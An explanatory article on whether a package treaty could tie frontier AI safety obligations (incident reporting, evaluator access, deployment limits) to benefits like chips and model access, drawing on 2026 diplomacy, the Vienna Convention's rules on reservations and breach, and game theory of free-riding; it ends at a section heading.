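# Can an indivisible package treaty bind frontier AI safety and capability obligations together?

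## What is a package treaty, and why is one discussed for frontier AI?

A package treaty is an international agreement whose parts states traded against one another in negotiation, and which a state can accept only as a whole. Such a treaty could address an incentive problem in governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government may want access to advanced chips, the best models or a large market, but may not want foreign evaluators to examine its companies' unreleased systems or testing to delay a release. If separate agreements cover AI trade and AI safety, that government can join only the trade agreement. Under a package treaty, it would have to decide whether the trade benefits are worth the safety obligations.

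No frontier AI package treaty exists as of December 2026, so claims about how one would work are inferences from treaty law, bargaining theory and the record of earlier packages on other subjects.

### How states make a treaty, and what makes one a package

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Negotiators agree on a text, and their governments sign it. For most treaties with many parties, signing shows that a state intends to join but does not yet bind it to the treaty's obligations, though the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty by formally notifying the other parties, usually after its parliament has approved the text. In the United States, the president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign can accede later, which has the same effect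 as ratification.

The treaty enters into force, binding the states that have joined, once enough of them have ratified it. Often this takes only a certain number of ratifications from any states, but negotiators can also require particular states to ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 such states and has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would run the same risk.

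Many treaties cover several subjects without being packages. Under the European Social Charter of 1961, for example, a state chooses which articles will bind it, above a fixed minimum. Other treaties let a state join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. Such choices do little harm when no state made a concession in exchange for the missing article. In a package, however, one state accepts a clause it dislikes because another state gives way on a different clause. If the first state later drops the disliked clause, it keeps what it received and takes back what it gave.

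A package treaty is one in which negotiators trade concessions across clauses and then require each party to accept the whole text. Lawyers call a treaty indivisible, or non-severable, when no party may join, keep or leave only some of its parts. Indivisibility alone does not make a package treaty, because negotiators can forbid opt-outs without having traded anything. Trading alone is not enough either, because the final text may still allow many opt-outs. The best-known attempt at a package treaty is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982.

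Governments also issue declarations and joint statements, which can matter politically but create no legal obligation. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but none of what heads of government said or signed about frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 was legally binding.

### The safety duties

Three duties recur in the proposals of 2026: to report incidents, to admit evaluators and to observe limits on deployment.

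Incident reporting means that a state tells other states, or a common body, when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, had reached nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026), this happened during testing, before any customer had the system, and an Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. A treaty duty to report would have required the US government to notify Australia, by a deadline and in a form that both had accepted beforehand. States have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026),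 Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition at a Security Council meeting on 23 September.

Evaluation access is the access to a model, its safeguards and its records that outside evaluators need to judge its risks. For example, developers who signed the Paris Call, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, promised to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists what the evaluators are to look for: help with cyberattacks, help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and signs that people could lose control of a system. The signatories would publish results that are not sensitive. Companies made these promises themselves and can withdraw them. Under a treaty duty, a government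 would answer to other governments for maintaining evaluators' access.

A deployment limit bars a company from releasing or using a model, or allows it only under conditions, until the model passes a test. The United States imposed something close to one in June 2026. After concern about a reported way around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that it remained unclear what evidence the order was based on and how anyone could review it. A treaty would have to settle both points before states could rely on a deployment limit, because a limit without a known test looks like a trade barrier to those it targets.

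Deployment limits are also capability obligations, a wider group of duties about capable AI systems and their inputs. The group includes promises to share chips or models as well as limits on building or releasing the systems.

### The benefits, and who holds them

Negotiators could offer four kinds of benefit in return for the duties. The most familiar is chips. The H200, a second-tier chip from the US company Nvidia, is the most advanced one that China may buy, and only under licence, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The June order showed that access to models is another. Days after the order, at the G7 summit in Evian, Macron made what he called a forceful plea that the United States not keep its best AI to itself, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share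 Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Market access could be a third. In a video message to a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they may sell, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The fourth benefit, and the one poorer states are most likely to lack, is expertise, in the form of scientific staff and evaluators they trust.

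A benefit can hold a package treaty together only if it is a club benefit, meaning one that can be withheld from non-members. Licensed chips and models that run on a company's own servers qualify. A model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public does not, because nobody can recall them.

The benefit also has to stay attractive, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips. In December, eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI and computing capacity. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen justified the effort by citing US and Chinese restrictions on advanced technology. A state that expects others to cut off its access will spend money to become self-sufficient, and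 each success makes the offer of access less valuable.

A package treaty's duties and benefits would fall very unevenly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. A state without a frontier developer would have little to report, open up or delay, so most of the obligations would fall on the United States and China. The United States already has the chips and models that the treaty would offer as a reward, so it would need another reason to join. One may be access to customers in states without a frontier laboratory. Another may be restraint by China, since Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. It is unclear whether either would be enough, and this is probably the hardest question for anyone who wants such a treaty.

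The treaty would bind governments, but companies hold the models, logs and test results. Each party would therefore have to pass laws that require its developers to report incidents to a national authority, give evaluators a right of access with some protection for trade secrets, and empower an official to stop a release. Countries would start from different rules. A comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, cited by Biometric Update, found a voluntary federal process in the United States and binding duties in California and the European Union. If a legislature refused to pass the required laws, its country would break the treaty even though the company had broken no law at home, and international law does not accept domestic law as an excuse.

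### The diplomatic position in December 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the UN in New York. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
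- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

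Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and nonproliferation.

The signatories pair oversight with benefits twice. They want stronger oversight without a wider gap between countries in access to what AI offers, and they ask governments for incident reports and shared expertise in the same request. This is the closest the text comes to a package, but it falls short of one because a country that reported nothing would lose no claim to expertise. The text also offers no chips or access to particular models.

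Twenty-two leaders from twenty states and the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch. They included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The appeal is not binding. Guterres welcomed it, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

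Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to proposing a treaty. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he told the General Assembly it was too late to ask for a safety pause while the United States and China press ahead, and called instead for institutions that can set safeguards. One option he named was a UN framework convention modelled on the one for climate change. In a framework convention, states agree on aims and procedures and leave most of the hard obligations to later protocols, which each state may join or not. The United States, for example, belongs to the 1992 climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. A framework convention is therefore easier to start than a package and, unless its drafters decide otherwise, much easier to accept in part.

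US officials oppose global governance of AI. The Irish Times reports that President Donald Trump promised at the UN to resist any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and that his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Trump also told reporters he would rather not integrate with China "because we're leading by a lot". A country that is ahead has less to gain from shared access than those behind it, which is one reason to doubt that benefits alone would bring the United States into a package treaty.

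Chinese officials publicly take the opposite position. At the same Security Council meeting, Ambassador Fu Cong supported a UN role and asked for a consensus-based global governance framework soon. China nonetheless did not sign the Call for Control. Fu also attacked Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperates on technology supply chains, as an exclusive circle that makes countries pick sides. A package treaty that reserved chips for its members would invite the same objection unless China were a member.

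The two governments have still reached some understandings. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The channel was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the notification mechanism as something the two sides had agreed in principle to explore, which is weaker than what they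 announced in September.

Bessent announced the main new result from Shenzhen on 20 November: the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so his account is the only source for its exact terms.

The US and China discussed AI safety and disputed access to chips in the same week, but neither made one conditional on the other. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention export controls. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with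 competition. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

The other agreements of the autumn show the same separation. In November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica signed a declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA, they agreed to act together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, energy and networks, but not to admit evaluators. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are in this group and also signed the Call for Control, but their place in the supply chain does not depend on the safety measures they endorsed in September.

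The Paris Call has more safety content but offers no reward. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. The United States was not among them, although Bessent joined the meeting. Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Call's principles would add some, and it is the clearest case in 2026 of a leader asking to make a benefit conditional on safety commitments. No state has adopted the proposal as a term of the Call.

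G20 leaders are to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), and Trump expects Xi to attend. AI is on the agenda, but Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that the US hosts set out in September to persuade members to create no new bodies for governing it. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety. The G20 cannot compel its members, whatever the leaders agree. On 15 December the UN General Assembly holds an informal meeting on responsible AI to prepare for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, has asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

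## How does treaty law stop a state from accepting only part of a treaty?

The general rules on joining, changing and ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. It had 118 parties as of February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China is a party. The United States is not, but its government accepts many of the rules as customary international law, which is unwritten and arises from general practice that states accept as law.

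Most of these rules apply only where the negotiators have not agreed otherwise. They give a package treaty some protection even if its drafters include none, but they leave gaps at each point where a state might try to keep only part of the bargain: when it joins, while it is a party, when it wants to leave, and when a party breaches the treaty.

### Joining with part of the text

A state that wants the chips an AI treaty offers, but not the evaluators, might try to ratify only the chapters it likes. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, partial ratification is valid only if the treaty allows it or the other contracting states agree. The European Social Charter, for example, allows states to choose among its articles.

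Article 17 does not affect the rules on reservations in Articles 19 to 23, however, and a reservation can achieve much the same thing. A state may make one when it signs or joins, unless one of three obstacles applies:

- The treaty forbids the reservation.
- The treaty permits only certain listed reservations, and this one is not on the list.
- The reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

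If the negotiators wrote nothing about reservations, the only remaining test is whether a reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and that test is vague. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention, worked from 1993 to 2011 to clarify this and related questions. Its guidelines are in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). The Guide does not bind states, and some parts have more legal authority than others. According to notes in a United Nations draft of the Guide, some guidelines repeat the Vienna Convention, and one appears to have become customary law since 1969.

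Under guideline 3.1.5, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. For a treaty with many interdependent rights and obligations, the assessment under guideline 3.1.5.6 must also consider that interdependence, the importance of the provision concerned, and how far the reservation affects the treaty. This helps a package treaty, because its clauses are designed to depend on each other.

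The next guideline is less helpful. A reservation to a monitoring clause is incompatible only if the clause is essential to the treaty's existence, or if the reservation lets the state escape monitoring of a duty it had already accepted and the treaty's very purpose is to put that monitoring into effect. Evaluation access could well count as monitoring, since evaluators would check, among other things, whether a developer had kept to a deployment limit. A government could then argue that it accepts the limit in full and declines only the inspection.

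If a reservation passes these tests, the other states have limited power to block it. The reserving state becomes a party as soon as one other contracting state accepts the reservation, and silence counts as acceptance after twelve months. If a state objects, the treaty still applies between it and the reserving state unless the objecting state definitely says otherwise. The reserved clause does not apply between them, to the extent of the reservation. Where a reservation excludes a whole clause, an ordinary objection therefore has almost the same legal effect as acceptance.

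Article 20(2) contains a stricter rule that suits package treaties. It applies when the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's object and purpose show that applying the whole treaty between all the parties is an essential condition of each party's consent. A reservation then needs acceptance by all the parties, and under guideline 4.3.4 a single objection keeps the reserving state out of the treaty.

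How much this would help an AI treaty depends on who negotiates it. The article does not define a "limited number" of states. A text negotiated by the United States, China and ten other states might qualify, but one from a UN conference of 190 states almost certainly would not, however closely its clauses depended on each other. The twelve-month rule on silence also applies here, so a reservation can succeed if no state objects in time. If the treaty were the founding document of an international organisation, Article 20(3) would normally require that organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation as well.

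A state cannot usually add a reservation after it has joined a treaty. Guideline 2.3 permits a late reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other contracting state opposes it. A state can get around this by withdrawing and rejoining, as Bolivia did when it rejoined the 1961 UN drug convention in 2013 with a reservation for coca leaf. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses "reservation provisions" more loosely to mean any possibility of modifying a treaty after it enters into force, which is a separate matter in treaty law.

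### Declarations that work as reservations

A treaty can forbid all reservations, but states may still make interpretive declarations, which are statements of how they understand a clause. A genuine interpretive declaration does not change the obligation and is at most one element to consider when interpreting the treaty.

A government can write a reservation and call it an interpretation, but the Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation covers a statement "however phrased or named". Under guideline 1.3.3 of the Guide, if a treaty bans reservations, a state's declaration is presumed not to be one unless it would in fact exclude or change an obligation. If a state makes its consent conditional on its own reading of a clause, the Guide applies the rules on reservations to that declaration.

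Whether a declaration about evaluation access is a reservation would depend on small differences in wording. If a government declares that its national AI institute will receive evaluators' requests and arrange the visits, it has not made a reservation, because the declaration concerns only how the state will carry out its duty at home. If it declares that the institute will do the testing itself and that it regards this as equivalent to admitting foreign evaluators, it has made a reservation under guideline 1.1.2, which covers promises to meet an obligation by different but supposedly equivalent means. A declaration that "access" means access to published documentation would also be a reservation if the treaty plainly required more. The hardest case is probably a declaration that the duty applies "subject to national security", because nobody could tell in advance what the government had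 excluded.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a vague declaration of this kind in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne, consisting of one municipal official, had fined Marlène Belilos over an unauthorised demonstration. The Swiss courts she appealed to could not fully re-examine the facts. She argued that this violated her right to a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

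Switzerland pointed to its declaration, made when it ratified the Convention in 1974, that it understood Article 6 as ensuring only "ultimate control by the judiciary" over official decisions. It argued that this was a qualified declaration with the force of a reservation, because only a reservation could defeat the claim. Belilos and the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the Court did, considered it a mere interpretation. The label gave some support to their view, since Switzerland had deposited both "reservations" and "interpretative declarations" in the same document.

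The Court judged the declaration by its content rather than its label. It found that Switzerland had meant to remove certain proceedings from Article 6, so it applied the rules for reservations. The declaration broke two of them. The European Convention forbids reservations of a general character, and the phrase about ultimate control was too vague to show which disputes it covered or whether judges had to review the facts. The Convention also requires a brief statement of the domestic law concerned, which Switzerland had not supplied. The government objected that it would have had to go through 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure, 26 of civil procedure and perhaps hundreds of municipal laws, but the Court did not accept practical difficulty as an excuse. The declaration was invalid even though no other party to the Convention had protested.

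The Court then held that Switzerland had violated Article 6. It treated Switzerland as a full party to the Convention without its declaration, because it was "beyond doubt" that Switzerland regarded itself as bound whether or not the declaration was valid.

### Bound without the reservation, or not bound at all?

*Belilos* was an easier case than many because Switzerland wanted to stay in the Convention whether or not its declaration was valid. Another state might have joined only because it thought its reservation would protect it. International lawyers disagree about what should happen to such a state.

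On one view, an invalid reservation should void the state's whole ratification and leave it outside the treaty, because a treaty binds a state only by consent. A government that refused evaluators in writing, for example, never agreed to admit them. On the opposing view, the state knew the limits on reservations when it chose to join, so it should bear the risk of exceeding them. The invalid reservation would then be severed, meaning it has no effect and the state owes every duty in the text.

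The Commission's guideline 4.5.3 is a compromise that leans toward severance. An invalid reservation has no legal effect, and whether the state is a party to the treaty depends on its intention. Unless the state has expressed a contrary intention, or one is otherwise established, it counts as a party without the benefit of the reservation. But the state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation. If a treaty monitoring body has found the reservation invalid, the state should make that declaration within twelve months.

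It is uncertain how far this rule is existing law. When the Commission presented its draft to governments in 2010, it cited modern practice on objections and decisions of human rights bodies and regional courts, according to a United Nations record. It also explained that the rule did not create an exception for human rights treaties, so the rule would extend to an AI treaty. Yet most of the practice supporting it comes from human rights. Austria's delegate welcomed the work as an effort to fill a gap in the Vienna Convention, according to a United Nations meeting report, which implies that the answer was not already settled. Within the Commission, Georg Nolte pointed out that the Commission had conceded in its own commentary that the presumption partly went beyond existing law, according to a United Nations record of the debate.

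Either answer would keep a package treaty whole, because the reserving state would either owe everything or be outside the treaty and entitled to nothing. The package would be damaged if nobody settled the question for a long time while the state refused evaluators and still received chips. The right to declare "at any time" that it is not bound gives the state a reason to delay, because it can wait until someone challenges it and then leave.

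In *Belilos*, Switzerland's declaration stood for more than thirteen years before the Court struck it down, and only because Belilos brought a case. In an opinion reproduced by Lexploria, a judge of the same court noted that nobody regularly reviews the validity of reservations when states ratify, and called interpretive declarations "often reservations in disguise". Under the Guide, other parties, monitoring bodies and dispute settlement bodies may assess a reservation, but an assessment binds the parties to a dispute only if it comes from a body with power to make binding decisions. Under an AI treaty without such a body, each government would decide for itself whether a reservation was valid.

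### Side agreements after joining

Two parties to a treaty may later agree to drop a clause between themselves. The United States and China, for example, might agree to stop sending evaluators to each other's companies while continuing to trade chips under the treaty. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs modifications among only some of the parties, and Article 58 has similar rules for temporary suspensions.

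If the treaty does not mention agreements by some parties to modify it among themselves, such agreements are lawful only if they do not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their obligations, and do not set aside a provision that the whole treaty needs in order to achieve its purpose. The parties making the agreement must notify the others of what they intend.

Whether the agreement on evaluators would pass depends on how the treaty sets up the duty to give access. If each party owes access separately to each other party, the two governments could argue that they are waiving only their own rights. If evaluators work for a common agency and every member receives their findings, the agreement deprives all the other members of information and should fail. Drafters who want an indivisible treaty therefore have a reason to make evaluation access a duty owed to all parties together.

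A treaty can also expressly prohibit side agreements. In *Further Development of the Law of the Sea Convention* (2005), Alan Boyle explains that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea limits them in a clause modelled on Articles 41 and 58. He quotes the Commission's view that an express ban makes clear that the parties intend to create a single interdependent regime that nobody may contract out of. Scholars disagree about what happens to an agreement that violates such a ban. Some conclude that its parties must end it and cannot enforce it even against each other. Others think that the main treaty merely takes priority over it. The second view gives weaker protection, because the side agreement would survive and its two parties might keep observing it until someone complained.

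If one state accepts another's forbidden reservation, the two are in effect making a side agreement to amend the treaty between themselves. According to a United Nations document on the draft guidelines, the Commission considered this incompatible with Article 41 and concluded that one state's acceptance cannot make a forbidden reservation permissible.

### Leaving or challenging one clause

Under Article 44, a party can use a treaty's right of withdrawal only for the entire treaty, unless the treaty allows partial withdrawal or the parties agree to it. The same general rule applies to the legal grounds for ending or contesting a treaty, such as a mistake about an essential fact or a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that such a change could occur if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

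There is an exception for a ground that relates solely to particular clauses. A party may then challenge those clauses alone, provided that all of the following are true:

- The clauses are separable from the rest of the treaty in their application.
- Acceptance of those clauses was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole.
- It would not be unjust to continue performing the rest.

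Suppose a member argues that the rise of a powerful outsider has made the deployment limit unreasonable, but that the member should keep its access to chips. It might show that the limit is separable, since companies can buy chips whether or not they wait for a test before releasing a model. It would find the other two conditions much harder to meet, because the suppliers licensed the chips in return for the buyer's acceptance of the limit. The limit was therefore an essential basis of their consent, and it would be unjust to make them keep supplying chips without it. The member would have to challenge the whole treaty or keep the limit.

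This is the strongest protection that a package treaty receives from the default rules, but it depends on proof. Under the Convention, the essential basis of consent may appear from the treaty or from other evidence. Governments may remember the negotiation differently years later, so stating the connection in the treaty is much safer. Article 44 allows no separation at all when someone obtained consent to the treaty by coercion, or when the treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. A victim of fraud can choose to challenge the whole treaty or, if the conditions above are met, only the clauses concerned.

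### When a party breaks one part

A state can also remain a party to the whole treaty but stop performing one duty. Article 60 lets the other parties respond if the breach is material. A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Refusing all evaluators would probably qualify if the treaty made clear how much depended on them, but missing a reporting deadline by a day hardly would.

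If a state breaches the treaty, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend it in whole or in part, or to terminate it, either between themselves and that state or for all parties. A single ally of the offender can therefore block this. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without anyone's agreement. A state would have a good claim to do so if its hospitals suffered from an AI incident that another government had concealed. But when a government refuses evaluators, perhaps no state is affected more than the rest.

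Article 60(2)(c) covers treaties under which one party's material breach radically changes every party's position regarding its remaining obligations. After such a breach, any party except the offender may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, since a state that has given up a weapon is in danger once another party starts building it. Deployment limits might also qualify. If one leading country releases a forbidden model, companies in other countries lose business by waiting, and their governments may face new security risks. Incident reporting fits less well, because the others can safely keep reporting when one state stops.

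These remedies protect a package imperfectly. A state that suspends the treaty with respect to itself also suspends its own safety duties, so one state's breach of a deployment limit can release several others from theirs. Article 60 also permits suspension "in whole or in part", so the injured states could stop supplying chips but continue incident reporting. That may be the sensible response, but it leaves only part of the treaty in force.

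The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a party that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others of its reasons and normally wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. By comparison, the shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 lasted 18 days. If another party objects, the states must first seek a peaceful settlement, and one of them can start the Convention's conciliation procedure only after twelve months. A supplier that delays also takes a risk, because under Article 45 a state that knows of a breach and behaves as though the treaty still operates normally can lose its right to invoke that breach. Drafters can replace most of this with a faster procedure, because Article 60 leaves room for a treaty's own provisions on breach.

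### An example: a reservation against evaluation access

Suppose twenty states conclude an AI treaty in which they promise to license advanced chips to one another, report incidents, admit each other's evaluators and observe a deployment limit. One of them, which has a large AI developer but must import its chips, ratifies the treaty with a statement that it does not accept the article on evaluators.

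**If the treaty is silent on reservations**, the other members must first decide whether the statement is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. They may disagree, and no court may have jurisdiction to settle it. If the statement is compatible and the rule on unanimous acceptance does not apply, the result can differ for each chip supplier:

| What the supplier does | Evaluation access between the two states | Chip licences between the two states |
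|---|---|---|
| Accepts, or stays silent for twelve months | Neither owes it to the other | Still owed |
| Makes an ordinary objection | Neither owes it to the other | Still owed |
| Objects and also excludes the article on chips | Neither owes it to the other | Not owed, if the two articles are sufficiently linked |
| Objects and refuses any treaty relations | No treaty between them | No treaty between them |

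The third response, under guidelines 3.4.2 and 4.3.7, is for a supplier to withdraw what it gave in return for the duty that the reserving state excluded, as long as this does not defeat the treaty's purpose between the two states. The reserving state then has twelve months to reject treaty relations with that supplier. In a package treaty, the link between chips and evaluators should be easy to prove. But each supplier has to respond separately, and the reserving state needs only one good supplier that doesn't withdraw.

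The arrangement could favour the reserving state even more if evaluators worked for a common agency. Duties toward an agency are difficult to set aside between just two states, and guideline 4.2.5 leaves the other parties' duties unchanged where reciprocity is not possible. The reserving state would then keep evaluators out while the other parties continued to admit them.

**If the treaty bans reservations**, the statement is void, even if the state calls it an interpretive declaration. Under guideline 4.5.3, the state is then presumed to be bound to admit evaluators, unless it declares that it does not intend to be bound without its reservation. If it does so, it is outside the treaty and has no claim to chips, so the state is bound by the whole treaty or not at all, as a package treaty requires.

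The state might still do neither. It could insist that its statement was a legitimate interpretation, turn the evaluators away and order more chips. Although a ban on reservations settles what the state owes, it does not by itself allow other parties to withhold the treaty's benefits. The suppliers would still owe the state licences until they had suspended the treaty for material breach, which requires notice and may lead to disputes.

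Suppliers no longer need to suspend anything if the treaty also provides that no party receives its benefits while excluding a duty. A state that excludes a duty then has no right to a licence as long as it maintains its statement, whichever theory of invalid reservations is correct, so a supplier can refuse its next order at once. Whether the state calls its statement a reservation or an interpretation also matters less, because the clause can cover any statement that has the effect of excluding a duty.

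If the clause applies only when a state "excludes" a duty, the state could avoid it by withdrawing its statement, accepting the duty in full and then delaying every visit over visas, trade secrets or security checks. The clause therefore has to cover failure to perform as well. But a supplier could then allege a failure in order to cut off a commercial rival, so someone other than the supplier would have to decide whether a failure occurred.

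### The clauses an indivisible text needs

These rules imply which clauses an AI package treaty would need. All are ordinary, and most replace a default rule that is too weak or too uncertain.

- **No reservations.** The ban should extend to any declaration that would exclude or modify a duty, including an offer to perform it by "equivalent" means. It should also state whether a party that makes a forbidden statement is fully bound or is not a party until it withdraws the statement.
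- **Essential basis of consent.** The parties declare that each accepted the treaty because the others accepted all of it. This gives them the evidence they would need under Article 44.
- **No side agreements** that reduce a safety duty or supply its benefits on easier terms.
- **Withdrawal only from the whole treaty**, with no option to leave a single chapter or annex.
- **Benefits conditional on duties.** A party has no claim to chips, models or other benefits while it excludes a safety duty or fails to perform it.
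- **A rule on breach** that names the essential duties, sets short deadlines and gives a body other than the accusing state the power to make binding decisions.

These clauses cannot compel a state to join. A treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent, and fewer states may consent to a stricter text. States allow reservations partly for this reason. In an annex to the Guide, the Commission wrote of the need to balance the integrity of treaties against the widest possible participation. If the treaty is indivisible, a government that would accept incident reporting and deployment limits, but not foreign evaluators, has to refuse all three. If that government is the United States or China, the treaty may keep its full text but not cover much of frontier AI.

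The clauses also provide no way to detect quiet non-performance. A government could report minor incidents and conceal a serious one, or let evaluators test a weaker model than the one its developer uses internally. It would have made no reservation and signed no side agreement, and the other parties would keep supplying chips because they had no evidence of a breach. Finke assumes that great powers would comply with limits on AI mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, but a hidden violation does no such damage until somebody discovers it.

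## When does tying obligations together make cooperation more stable?

An indivisible treaty sets out what a state owes once it has joined. Whether a government joins and keeps meeting its obligations depends on what it gains and loses by doing so. Economists and political scientists have studied these incentives mainly in climate policy, trade and military alliances.

### Why a safety duty invites free-riding

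Suppose a government makes its leading developer hold back a model for six months while evaluators test it. The developer loses six months of sales, and the country may fall behind its rivals. If the tests reveal that the model would have helped criminals attack hospitals, hospitals in every country become safer, so most of the benefit goes to other states. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A state free-rides when it enjoys the good without helping to provide it.

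In *Climate Clubs*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2015) calculated how much free-riding weakens climate policy. A country that acts alone cuts its emissions only as far as its own benefit justifies. In his simplest model, ten countries of equal size would each make a tenth of the cut that would be best for the group. Real countries differ in size, and large ones keep more of the benefit of their own cuts, but this raises the figure only to about 12 per cent.

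The incentive to free-ride on AI safety could be weaker than this, since a dangerous model may well do its first damage in the country that built it. The incentive could be stronger for deployment limits, because a state that ignores a limit can take customers from states that comply.

The incentive to stay out can be shown with a game in which ten identical states each decide whether to adopt a safety duty. Adopting lowers a state's own payoff by 5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If all ten adopt, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net payoff of 5. If one stays out while the other nine adopt, it gets 9. Whatever the others do, a state is 4 better off staying out, because it avoids the loss of 5 and gives up only the 1 that its own adoption would have brought. If all ten follow this reasoning, none adopts and each gets 0 instead of 5, which game theorists call a prisoner's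 dilemma.

If the nine adopters threatened to drop the duty unless the tenth state joined, the tenth state would have little reason to believe them, because they net 4 each without its participation and would fall to 0 if they carried out the threat. Threatening to suspend one's own safety duties in response to another party's breach has the same weakness. Nordhaus calls penalties of this kind internal, because they use only the payoffs of the original game. An external penalty comes from a different relationship, as when states that want to protect whales put a tariff on an uncooperative country's exports.

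Without external penalties, agreements on public goods tend to stay small. Nordhaus finds that when all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable, because each new member raises what every member must do and so makes leaving more attractive. He also reports that Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, reviewed existing treaties and found very few on global public goods that made countries invest much more than they would have anyway, and those few included external penalties.

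### How linking issues can help

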